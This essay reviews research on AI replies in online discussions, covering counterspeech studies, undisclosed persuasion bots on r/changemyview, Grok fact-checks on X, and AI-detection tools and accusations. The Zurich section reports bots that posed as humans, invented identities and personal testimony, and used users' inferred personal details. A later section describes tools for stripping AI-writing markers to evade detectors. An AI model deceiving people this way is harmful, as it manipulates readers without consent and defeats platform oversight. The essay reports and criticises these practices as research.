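AI replies do better when people only have to rate them. Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, asked crowd workers to judge Llama 2 13B's replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. For the basic replies, the researchers gave the model only the toxic comment. For the tailored replies, they also gave it earlier messages from the thread or the commenter's previous comments, or trained it further on how people in those forums write. The workers rated some of the tailored replies as significantly more adequate and more persuasive than the basic ones. The tailored replies did no worse on other qualities, including how artificial they seemed.

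The rating study conflicts with the experiment on X less than it appears to. Llama 3 saw only the hateful post in the X experiment, so the replies that Bär and colleagues call tailored resemble the ones that Cima and colleagues call generic. An AI also wrote both versions in the rating study, so the ratings don't measure whether people prefer AI replies to human ones.

The raters also hadn't written the toxic comments themselves, so they had to guess how likely a reply was to bring the commenter back to a civil conversation. A calm, well-argued reply may seem persuasive to an onlooker but infuriate the person it addresses. Cima and colleagues found that automatic measures of quality agreed poorly with the raters' scores, and those scores may be just as poor at predicting what hateful posters do next.

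In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 social media users to reply to two vaccine-sceptical posts, either alone or with one of three AI tools. The participants then rated their own replies on scales from 1 to 7.

| How people wrote | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
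| With an open-ended chatbot | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| With an AI tool that guided them | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Alone, then with an AI rewriting the draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

People thought AI made their replies more effective but less like their own voice. Only the open-ended chatbot significantly reduced their sense that the reply expressed what they really thought. Replies written with AI were more informative and elaborate, which could make them more persuasive.

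These are writers' opinions of their own work, so they don't show what a reader would find authentic. Unlike a stranger on Reddit, Dana knows how Robin normally sounds and might notice a change that Robin considers an improvement. The AI tools also didn't significantly change people's willingness to post their replies, although people were more willing to post replies they thought were effective.

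### Undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

The best-known test of bots posing as people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum. For each post, their system produced 16 drafts, a language model picked the best one, and a researcher checked that it wasn't harmful. The reply then appeared after a random delay, often around 15 minutes, so its speed didn't suggest that an AI had written it.

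The researchers randomly assigned posts to three versions of the bot and described their results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
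| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The draft's claim that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people relies on an unfair comparison. The human figure covers every direct reply to a poster, including hurried ones, whereas the bots submitted only the best of 16 attempts and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. The draft also includes a tougher comparison, in which the bot with personal information beat 98% of the forum's most successful commenters. But those people had chosen which posts to answer and had written their comments before the experiment.

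The researchers also counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts the bots replied to, leaving out those that were later deleted. If the three groups were equal in size, the bots earned about 70 deltas on those 478 posts. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the bots' overall rate would have been about 7%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives later totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Both rates are well above the human rate but far below 17 or 18%.

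The comparison between the three bots is more reliable because the researchers assigned the posts at random. The version trained to match the forum's style earned about half as many deltas as the other two, so sounding more like the other users evidently wasn't enough to make a bot persuasive. But the bots also differed in their underlying models. This version used a specially trained GPT-4o, while the others used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

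The default chatbot style may also have been less out of place on r/changemyview, where people have asked for long, orderly arguments, than in Dana's group chat. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments and found that half were at least 226 words long.

#### Did anyone recognise the bots?

According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but some may still have suspected it. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) had to reassure members that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3. People who knew the rule may have kept their suspicions to themselves or stopped reading. The researchers couldn't have known whether users were suspicious because they didn't survey anyone.

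404 Media reported that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 bot accounts (reposted by Administrata as *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people without telling its owner. Spam filters can react to how an account behaves, so the bots' writing may not have triggered the bans.

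The bots also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. Readers in other studies took signs of a personal life as evidence of a human author, so these inventions may have prevented suspicion as well as strengthened the argument. Users who gave such comments a delta may have been persuaded more by the false testimony than by the reasoning. The public archive doesn't record which model or version of the bot wrote each comment, so nobody can separate the results by model or version.

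#### The objections

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the bots had manipulated people without consent and guessed personal details from their posting histories. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the arguments their ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

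The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that people on this forum had asked for opposing arguments. The last point is partly reasonable, but people who asked for opposing arguments hadn't agreed to hear them from an invented rape survivor. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members.

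The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the project yielded important insights and carried minimal risks. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers withdrew the draft.

The experiment may also have harmed the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Nobody appears to have measured members' trust before and after the announcement, so the size of any damage is unknown.

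### Calling Grok into a thread

X's chatbot, Grok, posts under its own name, so readers can tell which replies it wrote. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests that X users made to Grok from March to May 2025. About 80% were replies in an existing thread. The most common purpose was getting information (37%), followed by checking whether a claim was true (18%), debating (12.5%) and joking (10%). More than three-quarters of the users in the sample called on Grok only once.

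"Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, and an AI classified 24% of them as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Some people tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post.

People respond to Grok less than they respond to each other. *@GrokSet* (2026) compares posts within the same conversation and reports that Grok's posts received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's. These percentages apply to each count plus one, because the researchers added one to every count so that they could take logarithms of zero counts. People may have replied less because they had no interest in arguing with a bot, or because Grok had already answered the question.

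Studies of other bots suggest that an AI label doesn't always spoil a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot could bring out a wider range of arguments even when it was openly identified as AI. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), Reddit users received symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to be either humans or bots. The awards didn't make users more active, and those from bots could make them less active when the bot explained that it had chosen the winner by lottery. But an award is a much simpler message than an argument, so this is weak evidence of how people respond to a bot that disagrees with them.

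### Does Grok protect people from personal attacks?

Correcting a stranger on X often leads to insults, which people might avoid by calling on Grok. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people made in their own words with 50 that involved Grok. The corrections addressed five false claims, including that mass shootings were staged and that an election was stolen. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person making them, while none of the Grok corrections had.

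The gap is far too large to be sampling error, but the study is observational, and the two groups differed in ways that could explain much of it. People chose whether to involve Grok, and those who did may have been calmer or arguing with less aggressive opponents.

The Grok group also included people who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true. Someone who asks "@grok is this true?" isn't telling the poster that they are wrong, so the poster has less reason to respond with an insult. A fairer comparison would be with people who asked the poster for a source.

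The way Caramancion selected the corrections may have widened the gap further, because each needed at least one reply. Grok answers most people who tag it, and its answer could have met this requirement even if no person responded. A human correction needed a reply from someone else, and on these subjects that reply was often hostile. The study also counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, so calling Grok an idiot wouldn't have counted.

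To test this properly, researchers could randomly assign volunteers who are about to correct a false claim either to do it themselves or to ask Grok, then count the attacks on both the volunteer and the bot. Fewer attacks would be a benefit, but they wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

### Do Grok's answers change beliefs?

The most direct evidence comes from a survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), in which 1,592 people in the US saw fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, another AI service that answers questions on X. The paper reports that the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

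When the researchers named the chatbot, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Both names identify an AI, so a general dislike of machines can't explain the difference. People seem to have opinions about particular chatbots, as they do about newspapers. This is consistent with DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), who found that warnings of political bias made a chatbot less persuasive.

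An older study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), however, found that fact-checks by ChatGPT could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, and the newer fact-checks came from different systems, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

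Wack and Warren cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). In Wack and Warren's own sample, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most referred vaguely to reports or searches, which makes them hard for a skeptical reader to check.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) comes a little closer to a real discussion. Participants in an artificial social network rated whether statements were true, and some of them received personalised replies from a bot. Their ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on average, compared with 0.1 for people in a network without the bot. However, the participants had signed up for an experiment, and nobody had publicly accused them of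 spreading a falsehood.

When someone asks Grok about a false claim in a real thread, the person who posted the claim usually isn't the one asking and may never read the answer. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers rarely reached many people beyond the person who asked. The most likely reader of a correction may therefore be someone who already doubted the claim.

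## Accusing someone of sounding like a chatbot

Suppose Dana answers Robin's 89 words with "ok chatgpt". Dana is guessing that a chatbot wrote the message, but is also telling Robin, in front of the whole building, that the advice didn't deserve a proper answer. Robin can argue about who wrote it, which has nothing to do with the laptop, or keep quiet and look guilty.

### What the remark does to a conversation

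The students in Vermont who described AI writing for Morgenstern and colleagues also read an argument about ghosting, which means cutting off contact without explanation. Person A thinks ghosting is never acceptable. Person B replies that this ignores context, because ghosting can be a safe way to set boundaries with somebody who might react badly. The argument ends when Person A answers only "this feels very chatgpt".

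The survey asked why Person A had said this and what effect it had. Many students pointed to features of Person B's text, such as "those dash things" or how it began by repeating Person A's feelings. Others thought Person A wanted to win or end the argument. One student described the remark as "attacking the speaker not their argument", and another thought it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up".

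The paper doesn't report how many students gave each kind of answer. Some who described Person B being silenced may have been answering the second half of the question, about the effect, without meaning that Person A intended it. Person A could have been honest about noticing the dashes and also glad of an excuse not to reply.

Either way, the point about safety remains unanswered, and it would be just as good or bad if ChatGPT had written it. Who wrote it would matter more if Person B had claimed to have ghosted a violent ex, because then Person A would need to know whether that had happened.

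The students only read an invented argument, so their answers don't measure how often the remark ends a real discussion. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, many readers now treat an author's use of AI as an excuse to dismiss the writing. That is one blog's impression, but it matches what the students described.

### When "AI-generated" means "bad"

People also use the accusation to say that they found something dull. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave a bestselling book between one and three stars. A language model rated how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book and classified 38 (4.4%) as accusations. Two of these did not mention AI authorship.

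Of the other 36 reviews, eight mainly cited the style of the prose, seven cited shallow content and four cited poor writing. Another seven offered no evidence. Only seven relied mainly on visible AI output, such as strange pictures, or on an author who didn't seem to exist.

At least one accusation was certainly wrong. A reviewer in 2024 complained that AI had generated most of a 2018 book, which was published before chatbots could have written it. Dibia also counts a 2025 review of a 2019 book as a mistaken accusation, but that reviewer wrote only that the explanations "read like copied from ChatGPT", which may have been a comparison. Both reviewers were objecting to writing that seemed formulaic.

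Dibia calls this ambient suspicion and distinguishes it from corroborated suspicion, where several reviewers of the same book independently point to concrete evidence. Eight books drew at least two accusations each, but only four had evidence such as AI-generated images or an author nobody could trace. The accusations against those four deserve more weight than a single comment that a book "feels like it was written by AI", although Dibia didn't establish who or what had written any of the books.

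Reviewers blamed AI for a book's faults more often when the book was about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Readers of books about AI may already be thinking about AI, but those books may also contain more AI-generated text. The study can't separate the two explanations.

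Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. This is only weak evidence that accusations are harmless, because a book badly damaged by accusations probably wouldn't have made a list. Dibia collected the critical reviews that Amazon's readers had found most helpful, so the 4.4% doesn't measure how many readers were suspicious.

If Dana means "ok chatgpt" in this looser sense, Robin can't answer it by proving who wrote the message. Even if Robin typed every word, the message would still be padded and lack a price.

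### From impressions to rules

Wikipedia's editors make so many accusations that they have developed a shorthand. During 2026, they mentioned features of the text less and less often when tagging a page, and Morgenstern and colleagues found that the editors' reasons also became much shorter.

| What editors wrote | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tags with at least four words of explanation | 63–78% (January–February) | 20–26% (August–September) |
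| Tags with only a link as the reason | Almost none (before June) | 30–45% of all tags |
| Typical number of points in a written reason | Five (January) | Two (August) |

Editors also shortened the descriptions themselves. Where someone might once have written "AI looking vocabulary", later reasons were more likely to contain only "vocabulary".

Until April, when editors cited an outside resource in their reasons, it was almost always an essay that lists signs of AI writing. They then began citing the clean-up noticeboard instead, and 1,475 of the 1,801 reasons that cited it consisted only of a link. Such a link shows other editors that somebody has already noticed the page, but it usually doesn't identify anything wrong with the text.

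A few very active editors don't account for all of the change. Between June and September, the number of editors who placed tags rose from 128 to 163, and the busiest editor's share of tags fell from 53% to 25%.

An accusation that gives only a link can still be careful, because the link may lead to a discussion in which somebody has examined the page closely. Before December 2025, editors gave a reason for only 52 of 2,717 tags, so even a link is more than most of them used to provide. But a bare link makes the tag harder to dispute, because the person who wrote the text has to find out what the objection was. If five editors cite the same entry, they may also all be repeating one person's judgement.

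Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, added a written ban on generated comments on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly (2026). Its moderator, dang, had said earlier that the site never allowed such comments, even long before ChatGPT. At that point dang was reluctant to add the rule to the formal guidelines, partly because it arguably followed from the existing ones and partly because the community was coping well.

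The Hacker News rule forbids both generated and AI-edited comments, because the site "is for conversation between humans". It applies to people who paste a chatbot's answer, as Robin did, and also to people who write their own argument and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. LinkedIn has defended the second practice, so the same comment can be acceptable on one site and against the rules on another.

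Under the same guidelines, users should assume good faith and avoid shallow dismissals. Replying only "this is ChatGPT" fits badly with both, even if it is correct. The ban gives readers grounds to object to AI comments, but a public accusation can still be rude.

Another argument against bans is that authors will use AI tools anyway and lie about it. The Scholarly Kitchen cites this argument and has chosen to press authors for disclosure instead. But people have been found to lose others' trust when they admit to using AI, which gives them a reason to hide it under either policy.

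### A detector for every reader

Substack, a newsletter platform, went further and gave its readers a way to test their suspicions. Since 21 July 2026, they have been able to scan posts, comments and replies with Pangram, the commercial detector behind some of the estimates of how common AI text is. The scan estimates how much of a text a person wrote, and only the reader who requested it sees the result. It works only on texts of more than 100 words, so Robin's 89 words would be too short.

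Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, announced the feature in a post called "Against Claudefishing". He coined "Claudefishing" to mean using AI to fake the human connection that readers think they are getting. "When I want Claude's opinion," he wrote, "I'll ask Claude." According to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*, Best objects to readers giving their attention to something they wrongly believe a person thought about. He doesn't object to AI itself and accepts that many writers use it thoughtfully.

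Best also argued that doubt harms writers, including those who use AI with care. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes his warning that trust suffers when readers "have to wonder if what they're reading is real". This loss of trust is the strongest reason for having a detector. If Dana's polite, long-winded neighbour loses trust because Dana can't tell whose messages are pasted, a reliable test could restore it.

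Writers on Substack can scan their own drafts with its AI detector, dispute a result or add a "How I make this" statement explaining their methods. Some welcomed the detector, including the freelance writer Sam Kriss, who conceded in an interview that the technology wasn't perfect but called it "good enough" (Weinreich, 2026, *Substack's new AI-detection feature has divided its community*).

Others objected to having to prove that they had written their own work. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*, one writer worried that the tool might falsely flag non-native and neurodiverse writers, but liked the new statements about methods. A content creator quoted by CJR called the feature "guilty until proven human". Centers (2026), in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*, agrees with Best about the problem but thinks the scanner encourages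 every reader to become an investigator.

#### How far to trust the scan

The best evidence in Pangram's favour is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors by researchers at the University of Chicago. They found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, in passages of medium length or longer. They suggest that organisations decide how many false accusations they can accept before comparing detectors at that level. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, gives the example of flagging no more than 0.5% of human writing.

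Small differences in this rate matter on a large platform. If readers scan a million human-written texts, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 wrong flags, while Pangram's own estimate of one in 10,000 would produce 100.

The false-alarm rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 scanned texts and the detector catches 95% of those, an invented figure. It would correctly flag 950 texts and, at Pangram's estimated rate, wrongly flag about one. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag 180, about one in six of its flags. Either way, its flags would be right much more often than the imaginary reader's, which were right only 21% of the time.

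But the published rate may not apply to the texts that people choose to scan. According to *Substack's AI Detector Isn't Broken*, the near-perfect results came from samples of 500 to 1,000 words, and Pangram's documentation advises against scanning short or formulaic text. Readers are most likely to scan writing that already seems formulaic, so they are testing some of the human writing on which the detector is least reliable.

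Two days before Substack's announcement, the essayist deBoer (2026) reported in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that somebody had accused him of using AI in one section of an old essay. Pangram rated that section, about 300 words long, as 100% AI with high confidence, but rated the entire essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, also with high confidence. These results conflict whether or not we believe deBoer, because the percentage estimates how much of a text AI wrote. If the first result were right, the second should have been about 6% AI.

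At least one of the results must be wrong, even if deBoer lied about how he wrote the essay. He could also change a passage's rating by surrounding it with other text. He ran these experiments himself on selected passages, so they don't provide an error rate. But they show that one section's result is poor grounds for a public accusation, especially if the accuser tested several sections and reported only the one Pangram flagged.

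DeBoer noticed that many people also misread "100% AI" as complete certainty. A reader who makes this mistake will treat an estimate about the text as proof that its writer used AI.

Some critics think detection will also fail because writers can get around it. The Next Web quotes Perry Metzger, a developer, as saying that people can train an AI to evade any detector. Mor Naaman, who worked on the early experiments with online profiles, expects writers to scan their drafts too and change whatever the software flags. Substack concedes that the tool can't measure how much care went into a piece, which would be true even if its scans were perfect.

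### Who gets wrongly accused

People who write formally are likely to be wrongly accused of using a chatbot. If "overly formal" counts as a sign of AI in casual conversation, someone who writes full sentences in a group chat will attract suspicion even if they have never used one. Many second-language writers learned English from textbooks and exams that rewarded this style.

Second-language writers can arouse suspicion by writing too correctly or not correctly enough. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) recalls a native speaker texting to ask, "Why are you so formal?" Some people still take Lizabeth's correct grammar for rudeness. One reviewer in Dibia's study couldn't decide whether the mistakes in a book meant it was "AI slop", badly edited or written by someone whose first language wasn't English.

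Autistic people report similar experiences. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) mentions an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails, and a student whose professor accused her of using AI. The student thought her "formulaic" style might resemble AI writing. Diagnostic guides describe some autistic people's language as formal or pedantic, but most of the research behind these descriptions is about children's speech.

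These accounts describe mistakes by people but can't show how often such mistakes happen. A 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite gives a rough idea of the scale in schools, with 10% of US teenagers saying that somebody had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on the teenagers' word and doesn't separate a teacher's hunch from a detector's result, and many accusations may have involved both.

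#### Errors by software

There is more evidence about detectors, but much of it is old. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 study by Liang and others in which several detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its product had this problem only with texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Most comments and almost all group-chat messages are shorter than that.

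Translation can cause the same kind of error. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and others. The detectors correctly classified 96% of texts people had written in English, but only 76% of texts people had written in another language and then machine-translated. A neighbour who drafts a message in Polish and translates it with an app has supplied all the ideas but not the final wording, so readers might disagree about whether flagging it as AI-written would be wrong.

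Chambers and Kelley tested whether AI detectors treat autistic writers differently. They collected nearly 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to 300 words. This time it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five posts per thousand.

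The difference is statistically significant, but it came from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The result is therefore little guide to Pangram or other current products, and it is no evidence of how human readers treat autistic writers. The researchers also had to infer who was autistic from the forum, and some of the newer posts may have contained AI text.

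The reason for the gap is also unclear. Detectors tend to flag text whose sentences vary little in length and text with low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. But the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable and slightly more varied in sentence length than the others.

In a newer test, a blogger called Cremieux used the AI detector Pangram to scan 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024, and it flagged none of them. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) discusses this test in relation to the claim that detectors are biased against African writers who use careful, formal English. If Pangram had that bias, it should flag such writing even from before chatbots became common.

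Pangram raised no false alarms in 150 articles, so its true false-alarm rate for similar writing is probably below about 2% (roughly 3 divided by 150). That is strong evidence against a large bias, but it can't confirm a rate of one in 10,000. The evidence would be weaker if Pangram's training data included those articles, a possibility Cremieux considered. Magazine articles are also usually much longer than forum comments, so second-language writers could still be at a disadvantage in a short reply.

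The scanner Pangram flagged a post that Lizabeth had written in a notes app. Even after Lizabeth shortened some sentences, it still rated the post as 67% AI. Months later, it rated the same text as 100% human. The company may have improved its software, but that would not have helped a writer whom readers had already judged by the first result.

### Why readers might be right to object

Anyone who receives AI text from another person can reasonably feel that the exchange is unfair. Robin pasted the answer in a few seconds, but reading it takes about 22 seconds at 240 words a minute, so 50 neighbours would together spend more than 18 minutes on it. If the first reader identifies it as chatbot text, the others can decide whether to read it.

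*A Silver Lining of Slop* (2026) describes a reader's frustration at discovering partway through a text that AI wrote it. This happens mostly in comments on sites like Hacker News and Reddit, but it annoys the reader more in blog posts, which are supposed to contain someone's own thoughts. *The revolt of the reader* (2026) warns writers to expect readers to run their work through Pangram, and suggests that anyone who sees nothing wrong with generated prose should publish the prompt instead. Robin's prompt was Dana's own question, so publishing it would have told Dana nothing new.

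Another argument, from *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, is that people who don't understand an idea usually write about it badly, so clear prose is evidence that the writer has thought it through. But a chatbot can write clearly about a muddled idea, which leaves the reader to discover the muddle. This is a good reason to read polished text more critically, though it applies more to a complicated argument than to a simple question about a battery.

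Whitcomb objects to people presenting AI writing as their own, which he calls fraud, but he doesn't mind good AI writing. On that view, the accusation is about honesty and matters even if the advice is correct. "Fraud" seems too strong for a tip about a laptop, but it would fit a pasted reply in which Robin claimed to have repaired one.

Accusations can also protect a community's norms. If nobody objects when Robin pastes an answer, other neighbours may start doing the same, and Dana may stop expecting to hear from people with experience. A single accusation could prevent that, but it could also make honest people with a formal style stop posting. None of the research on Wikipedia or book reviews measured either effect.

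These arguments justify a rule against undisclosed AI replies more clearly than an accusation against a particular person, because the accusation also has to be correct. Dana can avoid much of the risk of a false accusation by criticising what is visibly wrong with the reply. "How much did it cost?" or "that's a lot of words for 'maybe'" would be fair whether or not Robin used a chatbot. If Dana wants to know who wrote the message, asking Robin privately would be fairer still.

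### Writing to avoid suspicion

Some people who do their own writing now change their style to convince readers that AI didn't do it. In *AI Ghost Writing*, a blogger describes increasingly receiving notes that ask whether AI wrote a post. In response, the blogger adds unusual punctuation, invented words, sentence fragments and long sentences in the manner of Cormac McCarthy. These may be enjoyable to read, but they are partly there to prove that a person wrote the post.

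Other writers remove text. Lizabeth cut sentences from a finished post to satisfy a detector. While writing their paper, Morgenstern and colleagues noticed that they were worrying about every em dash and every use of "highlight" as a verb. They fear that writers under suspicion will use a narrower range of words and eventually feel able to express fewer things. So far, the evidence for this narrowing consists of individual experiences like these. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the same people's writing over several years.

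People who use chatbots can make the same changes with less effort. Humanizer, a free add-on for AI agents, turns the Wikipedia editors' essay into a numbered list of patterns to remove from a text. By 3 November 2026, more than 63,400 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing software. That suggests considerable interest but doesn't show how many people use it.

The editors compiled their essay for an encyclopedia, so a tool based on it might remove enthusiasm from a chat message that already has too little. The tool could probably delete "environmentally responsible solution" from Robin's answer, but it couldn't add what a repair cost, because Robin had never paid for one.
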